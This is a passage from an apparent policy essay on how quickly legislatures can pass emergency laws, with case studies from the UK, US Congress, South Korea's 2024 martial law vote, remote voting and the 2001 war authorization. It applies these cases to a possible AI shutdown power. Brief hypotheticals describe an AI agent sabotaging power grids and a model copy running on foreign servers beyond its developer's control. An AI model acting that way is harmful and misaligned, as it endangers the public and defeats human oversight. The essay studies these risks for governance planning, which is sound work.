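In 2009 the House of Lords Constitution Committee published an inquiry into bills that had gone through Parliament unusually fast. It counted more than 30 in twenty years, which one witness put at under five percent of all legislation. Some responded to emergencies, such as terrorist bombings, a banking collapse and a prison officers' dispute, but others did not. One corrected a tax mistake affecting owners of holiday caravans, and another dealt with the government's printer, which had been charging unlawfully for copies of regulations for more than thirty years.

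The committee accepted that Parliament sometimes has to hurry. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) recommended that the minister should first make a statement to the Lords answering eight questions, given here in shortened form:

- Why is speed necessary?
- What justifies it for each part of the bill?
- What has the government done to leave as much time as possible for scrutiny?
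- How far could outside groups influence the proposal?
- Is there a sunset clause, and if not, why not?
- Is there a way to review the law afterwards, and if not, why not?
- Has anyone checked whether existing law is sufficient?
- Have the relevant committees had a chance to examine the bill?

The committee also wanted a presumption in favour of a sunset clause in every fast-tracked bill. The government at the time preferred to decide case by case and argued that expiry dates can cause instability. If a minister's answers were poor, any peer could force a vote on the motion to allow several stages in one day, and the committee promised to recommend voting against the motion.

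One of its witnesses, the retired official Joseph Pilling, described how haste affected debate on the 1972 bill imposing direct rule on Northern Ireland. Ministers needed the bill to pass before a minister, William Whitelaw, travelled there on the Thursday before Easter, and any amendment would have made him late. Pilling had to write speaking notes explaining why each amendment was a terrible idea, but he could not include the real reason.

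By January 2010 the government had accepted that it should justify fast-tracking in a statement and in a bill's explanatory notes, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations* (2010). Ministers have since been readier to explain fast-tracking than to reduce its use. Northern Ireland bills were the largest group on the 2009 list, and ten years later the committee still called their routine fast-tracking "constitutionally unacceptable", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lords committee regrets 'constitutionally unacceptable' fast-tracking of Northern Ireland legislation*. The committee was less concerned about the 2017 bill that allowed ministers to begin the UK's withdrawal from the European Union, because the bill was short and simple, but it warned ministers not to treat it as a precedent.

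The steel bill did moderately well on these tests. The reason for urgency was plain, and ministers had considered existing law. Reynolds chose not to rely on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's general emergency statute, and another minister told MPs that it requires a risk of death. That seems too narrow, since the Act's definition of an emergency, as a witness summarized it in 2009, includes any event that threatens serious damage to human welfare. Ministers also explained why they left out a sunset clause, which answers the committee's question but hardly meets its presumption in favor of one. Baroness Laing, a committee member, complained in the Lords that two of the questions in the explanatory notes had not been answered. UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act* (2025) shows that the Lords committee that checks how much power a bill gives ministers published its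 report on 7 May, 25 days after the bill had become law.

### How much delay the rules cause

The Senate's intervening days are purely a product of its rules. Even when 80 senators support a bill and its passage is not in doubt, a single objection delays it by most of a week. The House also has waiting periods, but its leaders can waive them if they have the votes.

Most other delay in Congress comes from disagreement, and how many members it takes to hold up a bill depends on the rules. The Speaker alone can delay a bill for weeks, and 41 senators can block one altogether. By late November, the AI Kill Switch Act had spent 18 weeks in a House committee and had not got far enough to need cloture in the Senate, where two full rounds would have taken only one week.

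In the British case, Parliament caused almost none of the delay. British Steel had announced its closure plans 16 days before the recall, while MPs were still sitting, and the government kept negotiating with Jingye until the talks failed. If an AI system were doing serious damage over a weekend, ministers in London could probably have a new power by Saturday evening if they knew that morning what to ask for. Congress could act that quickly only if no senator objected.

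## When divided legislatures agree within days

A single senator can delay a popular bill by about a week. Longer delays usually come from disagreement, which an emergency does not always resolve. In 2016, Congress took seven months to agree on $1.1 billion to fight the Zika virus. But in March 2020, when Democrats controlled the House and Republicans controlled the Senate and the presidency, Congress passed three laws on the COVID-19 pandemic in under four weeks, the last of which cost $2.2 trillion.

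### Three laws in March 2020

In late February the White House asked for $1.25 billion in new money and permission to use another $535 million set aside for Ebola. The health department put the total at $2.5 billion, including transfers from other accounts, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *HHS Provides a Statement on the Coronavirus Supplemental Request* (2020). The request was not urgent in tone, and the White House (2020) told Congress that no agency had yet lacked the money or authority to respond. Congress provided $8.3 billion, more than three times as much, which KFF's *The U.S. Response to Coronavirus* breaks down by agency.

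| Law (2020) | Main purpose | House vote | Senate vote | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $8.3 billion for the health response | 415–2 | 96–1 | 6 March |
| Second | Paid sick leave, food aid, grants for unemployment insurance | 363–40 | 90–8 | 18 March |
| Third (CARES Act) | $2.2 trillion in economic relief | Voice vote | 96–0 | 27 March |
| Fourth | $484 billion for small businesses, hospitals and testing | 388–5 | Voice vote | 24 April |

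The second coronavirus law began in talks between Speaker Nancy Pelosi and the White House, according to Crowell & Moring's *President Signs Second Coronavirus Response Package Following Bipartisan Negotiations* (2020). The House passed it under suspension of the rules at about 12:45 on a Saturday morning. Policy Soapbox's *House and Senate pass Families First Coronavirus Response Act* records that every Democrat who voted supported it, while Republicans split 140 to 40 in favor. In the Senate, Rand Paul held it up to get a vote on an amendment. Leaders agreed to hold amendment votes and the bill passed the same day, according to EY's *Senate approves second coronavirus bill, sends to President* (2020).

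The CARES Act was harder to pass. Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader, released a first draft on 19 March. By Saturday 21 March, members of both parties thought they were close to a deal, E&E News reported. On Sunday, Democrats accused Republicans of abandoning the talks and writing the bill alone. That evening, a cloture vote on the motion to take up the bill failed 47–47, 13 votes short of the 60 required.

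Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill a corporate bailout with "virtually no oversight", according to the Press Herald. He also said it gave too little to hospitals, states and workers. Democrats complained in the Congressional Record that the public would learn nothing about the loans to companies for at least six months. McConnell forced a second vote on Monday and lost again, 49–46. All five absent senators were Republicans, some in quarantine, but even with their votes he would have been six votes short.

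A reporter asked President Trump that evening who would oversee the lending, and he replied, "I'll be the oversight." Meanwhile, his officials were privately agreeing to an independent inspector general and an oversight board, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Congress, White House on verge of $2 trillion stimulus deal* (2020).

Leaders announced a deal early on Wednesday 25 March. Democrats had won conditions on the corporate loan fund, more money for hospitals and more generous unemployment benefits, as WBEZ's *Senate Reaches Historic Deal on $2T Coronavirus Economic Rescue Package* (2020) reported. A letter from Schumer to his colleagues listed further concessions:

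- Companies that took Treasury loans could not buy back their own shares until a year after the loan ended.
- The Treasury had to publish the terms of its loans as it made them.
- Businesses controlled by the president, members of Congress or heads of departments could not borrow from the Treasury's programmes.

McConnell then withdrew a pending cloture motion by unanimous consent, and the Senate passed the bill 96–0 that day. The House passed it by voice vote on Friday, after a dispute over whether enough members were present. The 60-vote rule therefore delayed the bill by about three days and led to considerably tighter controls on the loans.

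In Brookings' *The politics of Congress's COVID-19 response*, political scientist Sarah Binder argues that each party feared being blamed for blocking relief while deaths and unemployment claims mounted, and she doubts that public spirit alone moved the senators. Leaders also made the bill bigger rather than dividing a fixed sum, so each party got what it wanted most, which helps explain why the bill cost $2.2 trillion.

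### No fifth law until December

The fund for small businesses ran out of money within weeks, amid news reports that large companies such as Shake Shack had received loans from it. Senate Democrats blocked a Republican attempt to only refill the fund, and Republicans then blocked the Democrats' larger version. Both sides settled on the fourth law, which added money for hospitals and testing, according to Good Authority's *Congress and Trump have produced four emergency pandemic bills*.

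The parties were already arguing about the next bill. Pelosi insisted that it include aid for state and local governments, which McConnell called "Blue State Bailouts". Republicans had begun to worry about the national debt again, and Democrats answered that Republican tax cuts in 2017 had added nearly $2 trillion to the deficit. House Democrats proposed a $3 trillion bill, but the two sides were still negotiating in late November. Trump signed the next major relief law on 27 December, eight months after he signed the fourth. By then more than 300,000 Americans had died of COVID-19, several times as many as in April.

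### Zika and Hurricane Sandy

On 22 February 2016, President Obama asked for nearly $1.9 billion to fight Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects. The Congressional Research Service's *Zika Response Funding* follows the request through Congress. In May the House passed $622 million, paid for by cancelling other spending, and the Senate passed $1.1 billion with almost no such cuts. By 23 June negotiators had agreed on the Senate's figure and the House had approved it. The president signed a law providing the same $1.1 billion on 29 September.

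For those three months the dispute was about conditions. The June agreement would have taken $543 million from unspent funds under Obama's health care law. It also limited who could receive $95 million of the Zika money, less than a tenth of the total. That limit might have excluded some clinics affiliated with Planned Parenthood, an organization that provides contraception and abortions. Senate Democrats defeated cloture in June, July and September, with a seven-week recess in between. As the new fiscal year approached, leaders put the Zika money into a bill to keep the government open, without the clinic restriction and with a smaller cut to the health care funds. Cloture failed twice more, this time over contaminated water in Flint, Michigan, before leaders promised to help Flint in another bill.

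By late September, US states and territories had recorded 23,135 Zika cases, according to Fortune (2016). But the administration had redirected $589 million of existing money in April and $81 million in August, and some members of Congress argued that it should spend that money before asking for more.

Hurricane Sandy struck the East Coast in late October 2012 and killed more than 120 people. The administration took over five weeks to send Congress a request for $60.4 billion. The Senate approved about that much on 28 December by 62–32, but the House let the bill die when that Congress ended a few days later. The new House passed a $50.5 billion bill by 241–180, the Senate agreed by 62–36, and the president signed it on 29 January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Action on the FY2013 Disaster Supplemental*.

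Opponents could argue that much of the money was not urgent. The Senate Republican Policy Committee's *H.R. 1* (2012), a notice to Republican senators, pointed out that the government would spend nearly two-thirds of the money in fiscal year 2015 or later. One part was urgent because the federal flood insurance programme was about to run out of money to pay claims. Both chambers passed $9.7 billion in borrowing authority for it on 4 January, the day after the new Congress met, but the rest took more than three weeks longer.

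### Five conditions for fast agreement

Government was divided in every one of these cases, so party control alone does not explain why the laws of March 2020 passed so much faster. Five other conditions might:

1. The shock is visible, and both parties explain it in the same way.
2. Losses grow daily until a law passes.
3. Leaders can divide the law's benefits among most members.
4. The president and the leaders of both parties want a law.
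5. The parties have no existing quarrel over the remedy.

| Condition | March 2020 | May–December 2020 | Zika | Sandy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared explanation | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Losses growing daily | Yes | Yes | Partly | For flood insurance |
| Divisible benefits | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, mostly a few states |
| Leaders want a law | Yes | In principle | In principle | Not House leaders at first |
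| No existing quarrel | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Time taken | 8 days for the CARES Act | 8 months after the fourth law | 7 months from the request | 53 days from the request |

The ratings are judgements, and some are debatable, but no single condition seems to be enough. The Sandy bill stalled even though nobody disputed what the hurricane had done. Congress passed no relief law in the autumn of 2020 as deaths from COVID-19 rose. In 2008, the House rejected the first bank rescue bill despite support from the president and both parties' leaders. Divisible benefits may matter only for spending bills, since the 2001 authorization of force passed without offering any to members' districts.

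An existing quarrel over the remedy fits the slow cases best, but a strong enough shock may suspend such a quarrel. Republicans had objected to unfunded spending long before March 2020, dropped the objection for a few weeks, and took it up again in April. The fifth condition may therefore depend partly on the first two. The list of conditions is better used as a checklist than as a formula, because there are so few cases and their outcomes were known before anyone drew it up.

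A rival explanation is that Republicans may be readier to accept emergency spending when their own president would take the blame for a disaster, while Democrats tend to favour the spending anyway. The authorization of 2001, the bank rescue of 2008 and the laws of March 2020 all passed under Republican presidents while Democrats controlled at least one chamber. The Zika and Sandy requests came from a Democratic president facing a Republican House. From January 2027 a Republican president will again face a Democratic Congress. That could help a relief bill pass after an AI disaster, but the benefit is less clear for a shutdown power, which restricts an industry instead of spending money.

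### Public rallies and votes in Congress

A popular explanation for unity in a crisis is the "rally round the flag" effect, a short-term rise in a leader's approval. John Mueller proposed it in 1970 for dramatic international events that directly involved the president. *Patriotism or Opinion Leadership?* (Baker and Oneal, 2001) measured the change in presidential popularity after all 193 military disputes involving the United States between 1933 and 1992. The average rally after a use of force was small and not statistically significant, though rallies were larger for full wars and for disputes that made prominent headlines.

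Evidence from other countries is even less encouraging for leaders. *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys* (Seo and Horiuchi, 2024) estimates the effect of 46 military disputes in 27 countries from 34,118 survey responses. On average, the disputes lowered support for the national leader.

Neither study measured legislative votes. A president can become more popular without getting a bill passed, and senators who disliked Trump could still vote yes in the 96–0 vote. Baker and Oneal also found that rallies were more likely when both parties supported the president's policy. The public may be following politicians who already agree, or the opposition may be supporting policies it expects to be popular.

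In *Non-Party Government* (2019), Curry and Lee studied bipartisan lawmaking using recorded votes on bills that became law from 1973 to 2016. In every Congress, an average of more than 71 percent of the House minority party supported new laws on first passage. For landmark laws, the average was 66 percent. Growing polarization barely changed these figures.

But these figures cover only laws that passed, so they don't show how often the parties agree or how long agreement takes. *Unified or divided government?* (Curry and Lee 2020), by the same two political scientists, includes failures as well. It tracks 265 policy goals that majority parties set themselves between 1985 and 2018. The parties failed outright on 49 percent of their goals under divided government and 43 percent under unified government. In 60 percent of their successes under divided government, they had dropped controversial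 parts of their proposal. McConnell did much the same within days in March 2020. Most of the goals were ordinary policy, so the percentages are weak evidence about the odds of success in an emergency.

The 56 Democrats in the next Senate will need four Republican votes to invoke cloture. Curry and Lee found that parties are now so cohesive that a majority can seldom win over just a few opponents. A Republican staffer told them that "Members tend to go in groups." If that holds, Democrats will probably have to negotiate a shutdown power with Republican leaders, who could bring far more than four votes or none.

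### Two kinds of AI emergency

Suppose that in February 2027 an AI agent damages the control systems of power companies in six states, and millions of people lose electricity for two weeks. The harm would be visible immediately and the losses would grow daily, but legislators might still disagree about the cause. When Hugging Face announced its breach in July 2026, it didn't know whose agent was responsible. After a blackout, some legislators would want to know whether a foreign government was behind it before they blamed a developer.

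Congress could probably agree quickly on money for repairs and hospitals, because leaders can spread it across districts and increase it until both parties are satisfied. A shutdown power offers much less to divide. It would benefit the whole population slightly, but the losses would fall on a few developers and the customers who rely on their models. Legislators have also been arguing over the terms of such a power since the summer of 2026.

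The relief money could therefore pass within days while the shutdown power waited. Supporters of the power would do better to put it in the relief bill, as Democrats did with oversight in the CARES Act, because Republicans would then have to accept it or delay the money. If supporters let the relief pass first, they would lose most of their leverage, and the losses would stop growing once the electricity was back on. But adding the power to the bill could also delay the repairs, as the clinic restriction delayed the Zika money.

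A disputed loss of control would meet fewer of the conditions. For example, a developer might find a copy of its model running on servers abroad and say it is harmless, while several outside researchers disagree and nothing has broken. Without daily figures for deaths or damage, a senator who blocked a bill would have little reason to fear blame. The remedy might also do more visible harm than the model had done so far, for instance if officials had to shut down data centres that hospitals use. Congress would be short of both information and agreement, and if the researchers were right, the damage might come all at once, before a law could help.

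Even without casualties, Congress would have a shared explanation and leaders who wanted a law if the president, the company and the leaders of both parties gave the same account on the first day. But the company would have to admit that it had lost control of its product, and a president who had opposed regulating AI would have to change his mind in public.

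## Keeping a legislature able to meet and vote

Even when party leaders agree on an emergency law, enough legislators have to be able to vote for it. Most legislatures have a quorum rule so that a few members cannot make law while the rest are away. A crisis can leave a chamber without a quorum if members are dead, too ill to attend, stranded far from the capital, unaware of the vote, or locked out of the building.

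In the US House, injuries would make a quorum harder to reach than deaths would. The quorum is a majority of the seats still filled, so deaths and resignations lower it. With 432 members, it is 217, according to the House manual. If an attack killed 300 of the 435 representatives, 68 of the 135 survivors would be a quorum. If it hospitalized the same 300, the quorum would stay at 218, and the other 135 could not pass anything under the ordinary rules.

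### The vote in Seoul

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, tried to stop the National Assembly from voting by keeping its members out. His party held 108 of the 300 seats. He began a television address at about 10:25 p.m. without telling his senior aides what he would say. Four minutes later he declared martial law, according to The Korea Times' *6 hours of chaos* (2024). He accused the opposition of sabotaging the government by impeaching officials and cutting the budget. A military decree then banned political activity, including the Assembly's.

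The constitution gave legislators one way to reverse this: a president must lift martial law if a majority of all members demands it (Library of Congress, 2024). That meant 151 votes, however many members were present, so each absence helped Yoon as much as a vote against lifting martial law.

The Speaker, Woo Won-shik, reached the Assembly at 10:56 p.m. and found police vehicles blocking the gate. He climbed over the wall a minute or two later, according to The Korea Daily's *Fence-hopping Assembly speaker springs into action after declaration of martial law*. At about 11 p.m. he called all members to the chamber. To Vima's *The six hours of chaos that dragged South Korea into martial law* (2024) describes how other members got in. Wi Sung-lac, a 70-year-old opposition member, wore a face mask and a hunter's cap and had his driver collect him from a convenience store in case soldiers were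 looking for him, then pushed past the police at the gate. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, used a livestream to ask citizens to come to the Assembly and had to scale a fence to get in. Protesters lifted another member, Jo Seoung-lae, over a fence.

Soldiers arrived by helicopter and broke windows to enter the main building. Staff piled desks and chairs against the doors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. South Korea's Constitutional Court found that Yoon had told commanders to "break down the door and pull out those inside" because there were not yet enough members to pass a resolution. He had also phoned the national police chief six times, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, and the chief had ordered a complete blockade.

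Woo entered the chamber at around 12:35 a.m. and opened the sitting at 12:47, according to ABC News' *A look at the events that led up to the detention*. Members shouted at him to hurry because the soldiers were coming. He refused to skip any steps, warning that Yoon, a former chief prosecutor, could dismiss the vote on a technicality. At about 1 a.m., two and a half hours after the declaration, members voted 190 to 0 to demand an end to martial law. Eighteen of them belonged to Yoon's party. The troops began to pull back, but Yoon did not announce he would comply until about 4:20 a.m.

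The resolution would have failed if the soldiers and police had kept out 40 of the members who voted for it. Asia Business Daily's *Kukhim, Including Choo Kyung-ho and 91 Others, Abstain from Vote* says that most of the 110 absent members reportedly could not get past the soldiers and police, though some were in distant constituencies and others chose not to vote. The Constitutional Court credited the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

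Members had to go to the chamber because Korean law requires them to vote there. Legislators adopted that requirement to stop majorities from rushing bills through in a room that had been moved or locked, according to Asia Business Daily's *Partial Closure of National Assembly Building Due to COVID-19 Infection Concerns*. Because of the requirement, Yoon needed to seize only one building to prevent a vote in 2024. Jo, the member whom protesters lifted over the fence, had proposed in 2020 letting members vote remotely during emergencies such as epidemics, with the Speaker's permission.

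Remote voting would have let members vote without getting past the soldiers, but Yoon's officials could have tried to cut the connection. WFTV's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that an appeals court found his prime minister had discussed cutting off water and electricity to critical media outlets. A remote result would also have been easier to dispute, whereas Yoon could hardly claim that someone had forged the total when 190 members voted together in front of cameras.

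In July 2025 legislators barred troops and police from entering the Assembly without the Speaker's approval (International IDEA, *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach*, 2025). A president who is already breaking the law might ignore this rule too, but it gives officers a clear reason to refuse an order to enter.

A constitutional amendment that would have let the Assembly lift martial law directly failed in May 2026. It needed 191 votes, two-thirds of the 286 sitting members, but 106 members of Yoon's former party stayed away and only 178 members attended (Son, 2026, *Constitutional amendment on martial law powers fails in South Korea*). Woo delayed the count for about half an hour, hoping they would come, The Korea Times (2026) reported. When the required number of votes is a share of all members, including absent ones, a minority can block a measure by staying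 away, without having to defend a position in the chamber.

### If most of the House were missing

American planning for a catastrophe dates mostly from the attacks of September 2001, when one of the hijacked planes was probably heading for the Capitol. Governors in most states can appoint temporary senators, but the Constitution allows only elections to fill seats in the House. Two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings, set up a Continuity of Government Commission to study the problem. Its report, *Preserving Our Institutions*, warned that a few survivors might act as the House under a lenient reading of the quorum rule, leaving most of the country unrepresented. They could also elect a new Speaker, who might then become president for the rest of the term.

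Under a law Congress passed in 2005, affected states must normally hold special elections within 49 days if the Speaker announces more than 100 vacancies in the House. *Continuity of Congress* (Petersen and Richardson 2005) describes the law's history. Even if every state met the deadline, the House could be badly short of members for seven weeks. The law also does not cover members who are alive but incapacitated.

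The House also adopted a *provisional quorum* that year, which lets it do business after a catastrophe with far fewer members. The procedure has several steps:

1. The House calls its members for more than 72 hours in total, not counting recesses, without reaching a quorum.
2. The sergeant-at-arms, its chief security officer, reports to the Speaker and both party leaders on the missing members.
3. The House calls its members for more than another 24 hours and again falls short.
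4. The quorum becomes a majority of those who answered the last call.

If 60 members answered, 31 would be a quorum and 16 could pass a bill. Whichever party had more members near Washington could exploit this. The four days of calls give others time to arrive, but they also make the procedure too slow for an emergency that lasts a weekend. One member objected that the rule was unconstitutional. The Speaker does not decide constitutional questions, so the House dealt with the objection by voting to go ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Procedures in the 109th Congress* (2005).

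The commission did not think these measures were enough. Speaking for the commission, Shalala warned in *Ensuring the Continuity of Congress* (2022) that Congress might be unable to function for several months if an attack killed most of the House. The commission recommended a constitutional amendment to fill the seats immediately with temporary successors, whom each representative would choose in advance. Brian Baird, a former congressman, told a House committee that this would prevent anyone from changing the political balance of the House without an election (U.S. House of Representatives, *Continuity of Government*, 2022).

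This proposal protects parties better than it protects voters. A representative could name a spouse or a donor as a replacement, and the public might not learn of the choice until that person was voting on a war. A House committee on modernizing Congress heard the proposal in April 2022. It considered listing specific steps but only urged leaders to create a joint committee on the subject, according to Roll Call's *Congress needs to take disaster planning seriously, Modernization panel says* (2022).

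### Massie's objection and proxy voting

Congress faced a milder problem during the pandemic, since nearly all members were alive and well but travel was risky. Both chambers often work with almost nobody present, because they presume a quorum until a member questions it. House leaders hoped to pass the CARES Act that way on 27 March 2020, but Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, made clear that he might demand a quorum and a recorded vote. More than 200 members therefore travelled to Washington and spread out across the floor and the public galleries. Massie made both demands. The presiding member counted a quorum, but too few members supported a recorded vote, and the bill passed by voice vote.

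Massie hardly delayed the law, but many members flew during an epidemic because of him. He did have a point, though, because if no one ever objects, leaders can pass a law of that size in a nearly empty room with no record of how anyone voted.

Seven weeks later the House began to allow *proxy voting*, in which an absent member authorized a colleague in writing to vote exactly as instructed. One member could vote for up to ten others. Republicans sued to stop it and lost in the Washington courts. Members of both parties soon used proxies for reasons unrelated to the virus, such as campaigning or staying at home with a newborn, according to Sneed's *Laws on veterans, 9/11 families and election certification face threat*. The House returned to in-person voting in January 2023, after Republicans won control.

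The dispute over whether this was legal continued much longer. On 23 December 2022 the House passed a $1.7 trillion spending law by 225 votes to 201. Of the 427 members who took part, 226 did so by proxy, which left about 200 in the chamber. Texas sued over one part of the law, the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act. On 20 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 9–8 that the House had not had a quorum, as National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Holds PWFA Was Unconstitutionally Enacted* (2026) reports.

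Judge Cory Wilson, writing for the majority, pointed out that the Constitution lets members who are present compel the "Attendance of absent Members", which would make little sense if absent members could count as present. He also relied on more than 230 years of practice. Judge James Graves answered in dissent that Congress has acted by unanimous consent without a majority on the floor since 1789, and that each chamber may decide how to establish a quorum. Senator Mitch McConnell had criticized the Democrats' use of proxies, but he defended Congress's power to allow them and told the court that the challenge threatened the Senate's daily reliance on unanimous consent.

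The judgment only stops the federal government from enforcing the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act against Texas as an employer, and the government can still ask the Supreme Court to review it. The majority did not decide whether members taking part by video could count towards a quorum.

Even so, the ruling makes it risky to pass an emergency law by proxy. A developer that received a shutdown order could sue in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi, the states the court covers, and argue that the law behind the order was never validly passed. The provisional quorum may be vulnerable to the same argument, because it also relies on House rules to redefine a constitutional requirement. According to Sneed, the December 2022 law was the only bill passed without a majority on the floor during the proxy period. The House could avoid the problem by using proxies only when a majority is physically present,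 but then proxies would be little help in a real emergency.

A group of former national security officials, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, told the court that Congress might one day have to act within hours when it could not gather. The Senate does not allow remote voting on the floor. In March 2020 Rob Portman, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, proposed letting the two party leaders authorize it for 30 days at a time in a national crisis, but the Senate did not adopt the proposal. When most senators cannot travel, the few present can still pass a bill by unanimous consent, but any one of them can stop it by pointing out that there is no quorum.

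### Remote voting in 2020

Other legislatures switched to remote voting faster. Brazil's Senate recognized a state of public calamity in its first remote sitting on 20 March 2020, and the European Parliament approved pandemic measures by email six days later.

| Legislature | How members voted in 2020 | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil's Chamber of Deputies | With an app on phones registered in advance | Someone else could use a member's phone and login |
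| UK House of Commons | Online from mid-May, then in person from June, with proxies for some members | Party managers could collect proxies |
| European Parliament | Members printed, signed and returned an emailed ballot from their official address | An intruder in the email account could copy a signature |

These systems let legislatures act, but they also strengthened whoever ran the proceedings. In Brazil, committees largely stopped meeting in 2020, so bills went straight to the floor and party leaders gained influence over their content.

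The British government let remote voting lapse after a few weeks and asked MPs to vote in person on how they would vote in future, which excluded members staying at home for medical reasons. Proxy voting later became so common that a single government whip, one of the MPs who manage their party's votes, was voting for hundreds of colleagues. This was convenient, but it made rebellion more awkward, since a rebel might have to tell the whip first or find another proxy. MPs also made ordinary mistakes, as when the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, accidentally voted against his own government in one of the first online votes.

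### Germany's small substitute parliament

Germany's constitution allows a 48-member *Joint Committee* to replace parliament if parliament cannot meet during a war. The Bundestag, the elected chamber, supplies 32 members in proportion to party strength, and the 16 state governments send one each. Germany created the committee in 1968 and has never needed it.

The committee can take over only in a "state of defence", when armed force is being used against Germany or an attack is imminent. It must first find that the Bundestag cannot meet in time or lacks a quorum. This finding requires two-thirds of the votes cast and at least a majority of the committee's members. The committee then has the powers of both chambers, but it cannot amend the constitution. Its laws expire no later than six months after the state of defence ends, and the regular parliament can repeal them sooner.

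This committee is much better designed than the House's provisional quorum, because its members are known in advance and reflect the parties' strength. The danger is that the committee itself decides when the full parliament is unable to meet. If all 48 members took part, 32 could put the committee in charge when the Bundestag was merely slow to assemble. The committee would also be unavailable in most AI emergencies, because most would not amount to an armed attack.

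Germany's Joint Committee, an emergency parliament reserved for a state of defence, was unavailable in the pandemic. The Bundestag's president suggested a similar body in March 2020, but the parties preferred to lower the quorum temporarily from half of the members to a quarter. They could do that by changing the Bundestag's own rules, because the German constitution, unlike the American one, does not fix a general quorum. A lower quorum is easy to adopt quickly, but it lets a smaller group decide for everyone, so it works best when the parties agree to send members in proportion to their strength.

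### Attacks on networks and forged members

A legislature that votes remotely depends on its network, and attacks have disrupted networks that parliaments use several times. In 2015 hackers whom Germany linked to Russian military intelligence stole data from the Bundestag, which later took its systems offline for several days to rebuild them. In 2017 attackers got into up to 90 email accounts at the UK Parliament by guessing weak passwords, and staff cut off remote access while they responded. In May 2021 a flood of junk traffic disabled Belnet, a network serving Belgium's public institutions, and several parliamentary committees had to cancel meetings.

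Of these, the Belgian attack came closest to leaving a legislature unable to work. None of the three stopped an emergency vote, and there is no publicly documented case of an AI system preventing a legislature from meeting. But the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can carry out a serious intrusion. A legislature dealing with an out-of-control AI should therefore be wary of relying on a network the AI might reach.

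Forged messages are better documented. In 2025 someone used AI to impersonate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to foreign ministers and a member of Congress. That October a fake video showed George Freeman, a Conservative MP, announcing that he had joined a rival party. A similar forgery could disrupt a vote by sending members to the wrong place. On the night Yoon declared martial law, members of his party received genuine but conflicting instructions about whether to gather at the Assembly or at party headquarters. Convincing fake instructions to the opposition might have kept away 40 of the members who voted for the resolution, enough to defeat it.

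No national legislature is publicly known to have counted a remote vote forged by an outsider, but legislators have cast votes for one another. In Ukraine, deputies pressed absent colleagues' voting buttons for years, until parliament made it a crime in 2019.

Remote votes in a legislature are usually public, which makes them easier to protect than votes in a general election. A member can look at the published list and report a mistake. This check fails if the attacker has also blocked the member's communications, or if the executive acts on the law before anyone notices. A legislature could require members to confirm their votes through a second channel, such as a call to a number that staff already have, and could wait an hour before declaring the result. It would also need a rule for members who regret a vote and claim that someone forged it. Asking each member to vote aloud on video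 is no longer enough, because AI can now imitate a face and voice, so staff would need some other proof of identity as well.

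## The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force

Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force on 14 September 2001, three days after hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. The Senate approved it 98–0 and the House 420–1, and President George W. Bush signed it on 18 September. Before the vote, negotiators removed a power to make war on terrorists in general. But the law names no enemy and has no end date, and it was still in force 25 years later, as Bomboy notes in *Looking Back* (2026).

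### Who wrote it

Timothy Flanigan, a White House lawyer, wrote the first draft by copying the 1991 authorization for the Gulf War into a new document and editing it, according to Radiolab's *60 Words, 20 Years* (2021). The 1991 law was about Iraq, but on 12 September 2001 nobody knew for certain whom the United States would be fighting.

The leaders of both chambers received the draft that evening, a Wednesday. They had decided to negotiate with the White House themselves instead of sending the text through committees, so no committee wrote a report explaining the provisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007) therefore reconstructs the history from the drafts, speeches and newspaper stories. The lead negotiators for Congress were Tom Daschle (Democrat) and Trent Lott (Republican), the party leaders in the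 Senate, and Dennis Hastert (Republican) and Dick Gephardt (Democrat), the party leaders in the House. Other members had to pass suggestions through them.

By Thursday the White House and congressional Republicans and Democrats each had a version of the authorization, according to Government Executive's *Legislators, White House draft authority for retaliation* (2001). House leaders had hoped to vote that day, but members disagreed about how broad the power should be. Senator John Warner, a Virginia Republican, wanted the president to consult congressional leaders. A few House members preferred a formal declaration of war. Robert Byrd, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, said he had not heard of any such resolution until that day. He was working on a $40 billion emergency spending bill and later told the Senate that he had not had time to study the text.

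The bargaining over the wording lasted about a day and a half, and senators and their staff worked on it through the night. Paul Wellstone, a Minnesota Democrat, said in the Congressional Record that until about 1 a.m. he had not thought he could support it. On Friday, senators from both parties discussed the final text from 9:15 to 10:15 a.m. The Senate then agreed unanimously to allow no amendments and voted before 11 a.m., while buses waited to take senators to a memorial service at the National Cathedral.

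The Senate had also agreed to hold no more votes until after the following Wednesday, so the resolution would have had to wait until then if the House had changed the text. The House gave itself five hours of debate and allowed one attempt to change the text. John Tierney, a Massachusetts Democrat, used it to propose that the president report to Congress every 60 days, and the House rejected the proposal. Members had also agreed that passing the House's own copy would count as passing the Senate's. This agreement mattered because the House copy printed in the Congressional Record's *Authorizing Use of United States Armed Forces Against Those Responsible* (2001) has "further acts" where the Senate's has "future acts".

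### What changed between the draft and the law

| | White House draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of force | "all necessary and appropriate force" | The same |
| Who identifies the targets | The president ("he determines") | The same |
| Link to the attacks | "planned, authorized, harbored, committed, or aided in the planning or commission of the attacks" | "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, or "harbored such organizations or persons" |
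| Future threats | Also "to deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression" | "in order to prevent any future acts of international terrorism" by the same targets |
| War Powers Resolution | No mention | Counts as authorization under it and leaves its requirements in place |
| Preamble | Four clauses | The same four, and a fifth on the president's constitutional authority |

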